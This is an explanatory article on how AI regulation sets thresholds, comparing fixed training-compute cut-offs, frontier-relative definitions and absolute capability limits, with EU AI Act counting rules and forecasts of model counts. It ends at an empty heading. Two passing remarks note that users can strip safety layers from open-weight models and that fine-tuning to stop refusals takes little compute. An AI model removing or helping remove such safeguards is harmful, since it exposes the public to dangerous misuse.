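# Thresholds for safe or capable AI: comparison with similar systems or an absolute standard

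## What a threshold compares an AI system with

In AI policy, a threshold is a line beyond which a regulator or company treats an AI system differently. Crossing it may require the developer to notify an authority, test the model for dangerous abilities, guard it better against theft or hold back its release. Legislatures set thresholds in law, and the larger AI companies set them in their own safety policies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's governor, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare some quantity with a set value, and give more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it.

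Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, so a threshold usually relies on a proxy, which is difficult to choose. A relative threshold is set by reference to other systems, so it can move even when the system being judged hasn't changed. An absolute functional standard is a fixed limit on what a system can do or how much harm it can cause, regardless of other systems. Much existing law falls between the two. It sets a fixed number but uses it to sort systems into a comparison class, which is the set of systems that a rule groups with a given system or measures it against.

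### Scope and acceptance

People debating thresholds often confuse scope thresholds, which determine which systems or developers a rule covers, with acceptance thresholds, which determine whether a covered system is safe enough to deploy.

Older regulation has many examples of both kinds of threshold, some of which Bommasani and colleagues collect. American banks with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets count as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve supervises them more closely, but reaching that size is not a violation. American consumer law limits lead to 100 parts per million in any accessible part of a product for children aged 12 and under, and a toy that exceeds the limit does not comply.

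A misplaced scope threshold makes a harmless developer fill in forms or lets a dangerous one go unexamined, while a misplaced acceptance threshold puts a dangerous system on the market or keeps a useful one off it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, conclude from this difference that a crude measure may trigger light and provisional duties, such as notification, but that burdensome or final ones should depend on a measure closer to the risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would likewise use the size of the training run only to pick out models for a closer look. The decision on whether to allow a release would then rest partly on what the model can do and, if they ever become reliable, on estimates of its risk. That training size is a poor measure of danger is therefore a strong objection to approving releases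 by it, but a much weaker objection to using it to choose whom to inspect.

A standard can also set two thresholds instead of one. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these, operators must usually reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

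A threshold for either purpose can be absolute or relative. The nuclear limits are absolute, but European transport regulation uses a relative test, under which a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites that principle as a precedent for the comparisons that AI developers now make.

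### Four points of reference

A threshold for AI can refer to an input or design feature of the system, to the current frontier, to a particular earlier model or other baseline, or to a fixed ability or level of harm.

The most familiar input is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Heim and Koessler warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. One Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, about 53,000 A100s would need a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the European Union's AI Act.

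That figure is fixed, but it groups systems by how their developers made them, not by what they do, so it isn't an absolute standard in the sense that matters here. A weak model from an inefficient training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP falls into the same class as the best model in the world, while a very capable model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP stays outside. The case for the number rests on three correlations that Heim and Koessler set out: more compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error on the data), a lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the errors accumulate. A model's architecture is a similar reference point, and so, more loosely, are the developer's headcount and the number of users, which Bommasani and colleagues also list as candidates. These can also have fixed cut-offs without describing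 what a system can do.

The frontier is the set of the most capable models in existence at a given time. People mostly identify these models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models' results can be compared. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses an unusually exact definition for membership. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. Small changes in wording matter a lot in such definitions. Koessler and colleagues point out that an official 2023 definition referred to "today's most advanced models" and that its otherwise identical successor dropped "today's". Without that word, the frontier moves as models improve.

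*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of "frontier" AI. One usage compares a model with the most advanced models. Another refers to highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A rule based on the second definition would still cover a dangerous model long after better ones had appeared, so two laws with "frontier" in their titles could cover quite different sets of systems.

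A threshold can also compare a system with particular known models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for licensing and oversight, considered applying regulation only to models more capable than those known to lack sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The regulated class would narrow as regulators learned which models were harmless. Rules that exempt a new model because it resembles an accepted one (the reference model) make the same kind of comparison, as do assessments of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. The baseline can also be a trend rather than a model. For AI systems that automate AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the past rate of AI progress, fitting a trend to it and checking whether a new model breaks the trend.

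Finally, a threshold can compare an AI system with a fixed ability or level of harm. The classic example is from aviation in the United States, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has no standard this precise. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds, most company policies contain capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that trigger safeguards.

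A fixed threshold can be set by a model's ability or by the harm expected from it, and the two can give different results. Anterola and colleagues compared company policies on cyberattacks and found that OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm at severe scale. The same ability can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's threshold looks absolute but also includes a baseline, because it counts harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Real thresholds often combine a fixed level with a baseline in this way.

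### One unchanged system in two different years

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of reference point matters. In January 2027, a company releases a model called Heron and never changes it. Heron scores 60 on a standard benchmark and, in a fixed test, can break into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without human help.

Suppose a country turned the Frontier Model Forum's membership definition into law. In January 2027, the best model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months scores 50. Heron scores higher, so the law covers it. In February, a competitor releases a model that scores 72. By March 2028, that model has been in wide use for 13 months, so Heron no longer outperforms every established model and the law no longer covers it, even though Heron has not changed and can still break into the network.

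A neighbouring country covers any model that completes the break-in test, so Heron is covered in both 2027 and 2028. If it had failed the test, it would not have been covered in either year, however it ranked against its rivals. A third country sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Heron's training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is covered there in both years too. But that rule would not cover a smaller sister model that was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and completed the same test.

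Whether it is a defect that Heron drops out of the first law depends on what the law is for. Heim and Koessler think that models beyond the current frontier are the most important to include, because their dangerous abilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. If the aim is to learn about such models early, dropping Heron is not a defect, since by 2028 an inspector has little left to discover from it and should be looking at something newer. But it is a defect if the law is meant to prevent break-ins, because Heron is still as useful to a burglar as ever.

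The functional rule also has a complication, because the ability stays the same from year to year but the harm may not. Companies might have patched their networks by 2028, or many more criminals might have taken an interest. Heron's result under a fixed limit on expected harm could then differ in the second year, even if neither the limit nor the model had changed. The difference would come from changes in the world in which Heron runs, rather than from a rival's benchmark score.

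### Five tests for a threshold

Heron's case mostly concerns time, but a threshold can also fail in other ways. Five questions help in judging a threshold: does it track harm, can anyone measure it before deployment, does it stay valid over time, can developers game it, and does it work for unfamiliar designs?

Anterola and colleagues offer a way to estimate harm. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then adjust the result for how the developer releases the model. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, can score higher on this adjustment than the same model behind a public interface, because users can copy it and strip out its safety layers. The multipliers are the paper's own illustrative guesses, but the structure of the calculation shows why a threshold based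 on ability captures only part of the harm, and one based on training compute captures less.

Timing, however, favors cruder measures such as training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts because it has to budget for it. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public only after deployment. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a measure can be known its determination time. They note that a regulator can hardly require careful handling of training data from a developer who learns only after deployment that the rule applied. Direct estimates of harm are also harder to make for AI than for aviation, where regulators have accident records and well-understood failure modes to work from. AI regulators have little of either. In practice, the measures nearest to harm tend to be the latest and least reliable, which is the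 main reason crude early measures are still used.

In the Heron case, the threshold lost its validity because it moved while the danger stayed the same. A fixed threshold can also lose its validity if its meaning changes. As algorithms improve, a given amount of compute produces a more capable model, which Heim and Koessler count as a reason to lower compute thresholds. They also see reasons to raise them, such as evidence that the models in scope are harmless, or cheaper computing that brings small developers under rules meant for large ones. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers need the power to replace the metric as well as change the number.

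How easily a developer can game a threshold depends on what it gives up by staying under it. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is relatively hard to game because, with the same algorithms, a smaller training run generally means a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower its score on a particular benchmark and lose almost nothing. Who does the measuring also matters, because a threshold that no outsider can check is open to abuse whichever of the four reference points it uses. Earlier AI rules in New York let companies determine for themselves whether they were in scope, and Bommasani and colleagues cite the widespread "null compliance" that resulted as a warning.

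Unfamiliar designs cause the most trouble for thresholds that depend on a class of systems. A compute threshold assumes that a model acquires its abilities in training, but some newer systems gain a great deal from inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that existing compute thresholds don't account for this. Comparison with earlier models has a similar problem when a new system works so differently that the earlier ones are a poor guide to it. An absolute functional standard applies to any system that can carry out a specified attack, whatever its design. But someone must have thought of the attack beforehand and built a test for it, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warns that it is hard to predict when a broadly capable model will acquire any specific ability.

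## Thresholds set by training compute

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly used training compute to pick out the AI models that deserve extra scrutiny, and they have set their thresholds at powers of ten. Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on how its developer counts compute, and the method for doing so is not fully settled.

### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text that its developer has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer runs forwards through the model to predict what comes next, then backwards to work out how to adjust each parameter. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. This gives a rule of thumb:

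C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters used to process each token (the active parameters), and D is the number of training tokens.

Training compute is easy to estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. The model uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10^11 parameters times 1.56 × 10^13 tokens is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives the same figure and attributes it to the Austrian regulator RTR.

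The compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, depends on which parameters are counted. The model is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a few of the model's many blocks, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP using the 37 billion figure, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Using all 671 billion parameters, it gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

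Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, noted that no law at the time said how to treat mixture-of-experts models. She recommended counting the compute for every expert, since the model's performance depends on all of them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mostly settle the question the other way, though only implicitly. Their version of the formula uses total parameters, but they offer it only for dense models, which use every parameter in each pass. Their general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, and an idle parameter performs no operations. On that reading, the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 (its initial training on a broad body of text) counts as 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

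A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at an assumed 50% utilisation come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The utilisation figure is the least certain input, and at 35% the same hours would give 4.6 × 10^23. The guidelines accept any good-faith estimate that is accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 may have used slightly more than 10^25.

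For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts pre-training and all other compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of private synthetic data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. If it merges two models, it must add the compute of both. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments that informed only its staff. The Commission also counts training that the same developer does after release, because it treats this as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model released at 9 × 10^24 could therefore cross the threshold a year later with further training.

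Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute (up to 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model). Measuring compute again for every fine-tuned version would also be burdensome. But they were writing in 2024, before long runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score, became a routine part of building reasoning models, so the 1% figure now looks dated. Leaving a stage uncounted would also give developers a reason to move work into it.

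### The figures in law

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models. The European Commission's guidelines treat training compute of 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller examples were research models from academics and non-profits, unrepresentative of those it wanted to cover.

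The Commission meant the threshold of 10^23 FLOP to be typical of models with about a billion parameters, but its remaining examples show that the fit is loose. One model has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters, more than six times as many, but falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens. The guidelines allow for exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a versatile model can count as general-purpose even if its training took less than 10^23 FLOP.

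The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can also apply it to models below the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the large training run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

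The compute count can now affect whether a provider is fined. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The 10^25 figure appears to be unchanged by this year's revision of the Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation of 27 July postpones duties for "high-risk" systems but doesn't suspend or postpone those for general-purpose models. Another Mondaq legal update (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but the Commission's own document is dated 18 July 2025, so the later year is probably a mistake and not a sign of a new edition.

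American thresholds are higher than the EU's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26, counts later fine-tuning towards it, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is over the EU threshold but well under those in California and New York, while DeepSeek-V3 is under all of them.

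Hooker complains that none of the policies justified its choice of compute threshold. Heim and Koessler supply a rationale after the fact, based on the best models of mid-2024. They found one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported more than 10^25 FLOP, and a few others, such as GPT-4, that outside estimates put above that level. Nobody had reported a model above 10^26. The European threshold therefore covered the most advanced models of the time, while the American one would apply only to later models.

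The revoked order also had a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Hooker reports that one protein model already exceeded this threshold sixfold without appearing clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. The word "primarily" also left a loophole, because a developer could keep biological sequences below half of the training data so that the general threshold, a thousand times higher, applied instead. Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, can handle biological sequences but probably wouldn't have counted as a biological model under the order.

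### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

Under the rule of thumb, training all N parameters on D′ new tokens takes 6 × N × D′ operations. N cancels out, so this exceeds a third of the original compute exactly when D′ exceeds a third of D. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is about 5.2 trillion new tokens, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and for DeepSeek-V3 it is about 4.9 trillion, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission chose a ratio so that the size of the original model would not affect how much new data a company could add.

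This makes the threshold relative. A company that uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP for further training becomes the provider of the modified model if it started from DeepSeek-V3, but not if it started from Llama. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other.

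The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion of using more than a third of the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute uses about a thirtieth of that amount. Modifications above the threshold will plausibly change a model's abilities or risks significantly, as the guidelines expect, but many smaller ones will too. For example, fine-tuning an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes little data, so it adds little compute but may greatly increase the risk.

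### The case for compute and the case against

Heim and Koessler see two practical advantages in training compute besides its correlation with ability and the fact that it can be estimated early. Outsiders can check it, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long without seeing the model's design or data. It also tracks cost. At 2024 rental prices, they estimate that the compute for a final training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. Most academics and small firms would fall below a threshold at that level.

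*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that governments have so far relied on training compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Cloud billing records could be used for checks today. Software has also distinguished AI training from other work in data centres with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Chips that reliably count their own operations would need between 18 months and four years of development, then about four more years to become common enough for such checks.

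The argument from cost is stronger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that measuring dangerous abilities directly, as critics want, would require testing every new model, which would burden start-ups far more than a compute threshold does.

Hooker mainly objects that the relationship between compute and ability is too unstable to support a fixed threshold. She cites Llama-3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models below 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

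These comparisons are weaker than they look because they compare models by size, not training compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. The rule of thumb gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so a gap of more than twentyfold in parameters shrinks to about fivefold in compute. The small model's better performance is partly due to longer training, which a compute threshold does count. But a fivefold gap is still large enough for a threshold to cover the weaker model and miss the better one.

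Some of her other complaints hold up better. Two models with the same training compute fall into the same class even if only one has had safety training. Models for many languages need more compute to reach the same quality in each, so a single threshold penalises developers for serving more people. Extra inference compute can also make a model below a threshold as capable as one above it, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also warns. The Commission's guidelines have since supplied much of what she found missing from the counting rules in 2024.

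Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her essay into advice for policymakers. Her affiliation is relevant, but it doesn't make her examples wrong. Heim and Koessler reply that she neglects the limited purpose of compute thresholds, which is to choose models for inspection. Their reply weakens her claim that such thresholds are likely to fail to reduce risk, but it doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

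Dean Ball, a policy writer, raises another objection in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He argues that a compute threshold gives AI developers one more reason to reduce their use of compute, which they were already doing. American banking law supervises banks more strictly as they grow, and this is workable because banks generally want to grow anyway. Compute, by contrast, is a cost, and companies try to reduce their costs whether or not a regulator is watching. Start-ups and universities can't afford much compute, Chinese developers face export controls on chips, and even the largest companies save millions from small gains in efficiency.

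Heim and Koessler consider a similar objection and rightly describe better algorithms as natural progress rather than active circumvention. The objection still holds, though, because a model that acquires a dangerous ability with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is outside the European presumption whatever its developer's motives.

But Ball's argument also has a gap, because the leading developers have kept using more compute even as training has become more efficient. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute in notable training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, largely because companies kept investing more in larger models, which had proved more capable. Greater efficiency therefore brings followers' models below the threshold much more than leaders' models. This suits the threshold's purpose in the Transformer essay, which is to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, presumably in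 one of the largest models. The essay openly sets aside what should happen later, when smaller models gain the same ability.

### How fast a fixed number erodes

The later problem is easy to put into figures. Suppose that a model needs C0 operations today to reach some fixed ability, and that better algorithms and data divide this requirement by g every year. After t years, the requirement is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

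The table starts from an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP.

| Years later | If g = 3 | If g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At the faster rate, the training compute needed for an ability would fall from the EU's threshold for systemic risk to below 10^23 floating-point operations, which the EU treats as a sign of a general-purpose model, in a little over two and a half years. At the slower rate, this would take a little over four years.

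Nobody knows g well. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Even within this one study's range, the requirement for a 10^25 ability could be anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^23 after two years. The study also measured how well models predict text, which isn't the same as how well they help someone attack a power grid. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains it could account for depend on scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly than earlier work assumed. If so, a single g for everyone is too simple, and the lower rows of the table may be too pessimistic.

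These estimates also leave out gains from improvements after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Heim and Koessler cite work that puts these gains at up to the equivalent of five to 20 times more training compute, but they don't expect them to let a model skip several generations.

The two models from 2024 show erosion in practice, and also how hard it is to measure. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the compute. If five months of general progress explained the whole difference, g would be about 350, which is implausibly high. Most of the difference must come from choices the two developers made, including Meta's decision to build a dense model. The cause matters less to a regulator than the result, which is that the EU's presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B but not the comparably able DeepSeek-V3.

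### Too low and too high at once

Suppose a legislature set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP because the best models were trained with that much compute and a worrying ability first appeared at that level. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the largest will use 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP two years later. A run of 10^25 will then be a sixteenth of that, and many more companies will be able to afford one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year (g = 3), the worrying ability will take only 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after the same two years.

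The legislature would have had to raise its threshold sixteenfold to keep covering only the largest runs, or cut it to a ninth to keep covering the ability. Those two thresholds are already 144 times apart, and the gap grows twelvefold every year.

The two errors aren't equally bad. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in the later year is at least as capable as one trained with the same compute in the earlier year, unless its developer wasted the compute. If the earlier capability was dangerous, it is right to cover the many newer models above the threshold, even if they look ordinary beside the latest release. Covering them is a false alarm only if experience has shown that the capability was harmless or that society has learned to cope with it. But if the threshold was worth having, failing to cover equally capable models below it is clearly an error.

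Yet most of the pressure is to raise the threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. That would free Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption of systemic risk and still leave DeepSeek-V3 outside it. The Act lets the Commission amend the figure in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", although Heim and Koessler point out that more efficient hardware doesn't make a model trained with a given amount of compute more dangerous.

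Ball's Hyperdimensional is the most pessimistic about these thresholds. It argues that if regulators keep raising the threshold, they will end up supervising a few giant companies that already test their models, while smaller developers soon reach the same abilities unobserved. If regulators don't raise it, much of the industry will come under supervision. Ball would stop using compute to trigger regulation and keep it, at most, for reporting by the largest developers.

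The remaining option is to lower the threshold as the compute needed for a given ability falls, but a threshold of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would cover many of the start-ups and university groups that compute thresholds were supposed to spare. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of that size costs less than $800,000. They also cite a doubling of computing power per dollar about every two years, which would lower the cost to roughly $400,000 by the time the lower threshold was needed.

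## Thresholds that move with the most advanced models

A legislature can write a rule that covers whichever models are close to the frontier at the time, instead of revising a compute figure every few years. The threshold then rises automatically as the best models improve. The EU's AI Act has such a rule alongside its fixed figure of 10^25 FLOP, and the two don't always cover the same models.

### How close is close

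Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, this is because systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The compute figure only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission could still classify a model like DeepSeek-V3 as posing systemic risk by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

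Article 3(64) doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced". Read strictly, the phrase covers only the leading model and its equals, but it could also mean the best three or the best 30.

The British government chose nearly the same words for the AI safety summit it hosted in 2023. Its definition, as quoted in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" is the day the government wrote the definition, almost every serious model since then meets the standard. The definition in the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 leaves out "today", so its standard moves with the most advanced models. It also covers AI systems as well as models.

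Two other definitions do have a width, measured in time. The Frontier Model Forum's uses 12 months of wide deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits for any system that is at most a year behind the best across a wide range of general benchmarks. Let s be a model's score and F(t) the best score that any model has reached by date t.

| Definition | A model belongs to the frontier at date t if |
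|---|---|
| EU AI Act, read strictly | s ≥ F(t) |
| Frontier Model Forum | s is higher than the score of every other model in wide deployment since t − 12 months or earlier |
| Brundage and colleagues | s ≥ F(t − 12 months) |

The last two thresholds are similar but can give different results. A model kept in-house doesn't move the Forum's threshold, because the Forum compares only with widely deployed models. The Forum also accepts "high-risk capability assessments" as evidence, so a model could qualify by being unusually good at something dangerous. Brundage and colleagues rely on general benchmarks and concede that these would miss a specialised system that has one dangerous ability but scores poorly otherwise. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, any of which would trigger an audit.

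All of these definitions need a way to rank models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests one for the EU's definition. The study was written for the Commission's research centre but doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Its method starts from a table of many models' scores on varied benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so principal components analysis, a statistical technique, can compress the table into one or a few numbers per model that preserve most of the differences between models. A regulator could then see how far a new model is from the leaders, but would still have to decide how far behind them a model can be and still meet the definition.

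### How many models each threshold covers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, compares fixed and moving compute thresholds by forecasting how many models each would cover up to 2028. The data come from the research institute Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes models that are, for example, highly cited, expensive to train or widely used. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to the 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024, because the list tends to lag new releases by some months.

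The forecast starts with the world's total AI compute. Past training runs suggest that this grows 6.3 times a year, while a separate forecast of chip supply and use suggests 3.4 times. The forecast uses a weighted average of about 4.1, giving the lower figure three times the weight. It then allocates 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. This training compute is divided among models of different sizes in past proportions. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run used about 90% of training compute, and those in the next factor of ten used 8.6%. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's total. A program draws models at random in each size band until the band's compute runs out, and repeats the whole process 1,000 times.

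The medians are as follows.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all models to date | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all models to date | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The 90% range for 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. For the moving threshold, it is 6 to 35 models a year.

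Going by the medians, about 48 new models cross 10^25 in 2028, so a regulator would take in roughly three times as many new models that year as under the moving threshold. Comparing 165 with 15 overstates the difference, because 165 is a total accumulated over several years and 15 is the count for a single year.

The flat bottom row also owes a good deal to the assumptions. Suppose the year's training compute is T and the largest run takes a share s of it. Models within a factor of ten of that run receive about 0.9T. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one uses about 0.39 times as much compute as the largest, or 0.39sT. The number of models is then about

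0.9T / 0.39sT ≈ 2.3 / s

T cancels, so growth in total compute does not change the answer. The answer is 14 or 15 if s is 16%, around the middle of the assumed range, and 46 if s is 5% because many companies can afford a run of the largest size. The moving threshold therefore keeps the class small only while training stays concentrated in a few companies.

The record still gives the idea some support. Between 2020 and 2023, the number of models on Epoch AI's list above 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 to 54, while the yearly number within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7, 19, 16 and 11. All of these counts fall inside the forecast's 90% ranges, but this is a weaker check than it sounds because the forecast's parameters came from the same years. The later counts are more useful. The forecast gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-April 2025 Epoch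 AI had counted about 30, a pace that would match the median forecast of about 45 by December. Only two models had passed 10^26 FLOP by mid-April, against a median forecast of seven for the end of the year.

These counts don't directly measure how many models fall under the EU's rules. They would be too high if some of the models never reach the European market. The forecast also leaves out companies that modify existing models, though they may have duties under the rules too.

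The forecast for 2024 has 31 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, about twice as many as in later years, because that run (GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25) was small compared with the rest of the compute being used for training. When the largest run stops growing, a threshold set at a tenth of its compute covers more models. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues note that a slowdown in benchmark scores would leave very few systems in scope of a threshold set by a time lag, because the best score of a year ago would be nearly as high as today's. In the same year, a regulator could therefore have twice as much work under one rule and almost none under the other, though both are meant to follow the frontier.

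### Five to fifteen providers

The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, wanted the class to stay small because they read the Act as concerned with risks specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. Their statement, published with the final Code in July 2025 and reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, says they drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. The 10^25 figure may have matched their reading of the Act when it applied to a handful of models, but they expected it to cover hundreds within a few years.

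Their number refers to companies, and each company may release several models a year, so it fits quite well with a forecast of about 15 new models near the frontier. The chairs suggested that the Commission raise the compute threshold, let providers contest the presumption quickly, look for criteria other than compute, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

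Under the last suggestion, the duties could lapse even as a risk becomes more widespread. For example, if one leading model can help to sabotage a power grid in 2026 and 20 ordinary models can do so in 2028, the risk is no longer specific to the frontier and the duties no longer apply. The chairs' reading may well be right as a matter of law, but it makes sense as policy only if someone has dealt with the risk in the meantime.

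### GPT-5 thirteen months later

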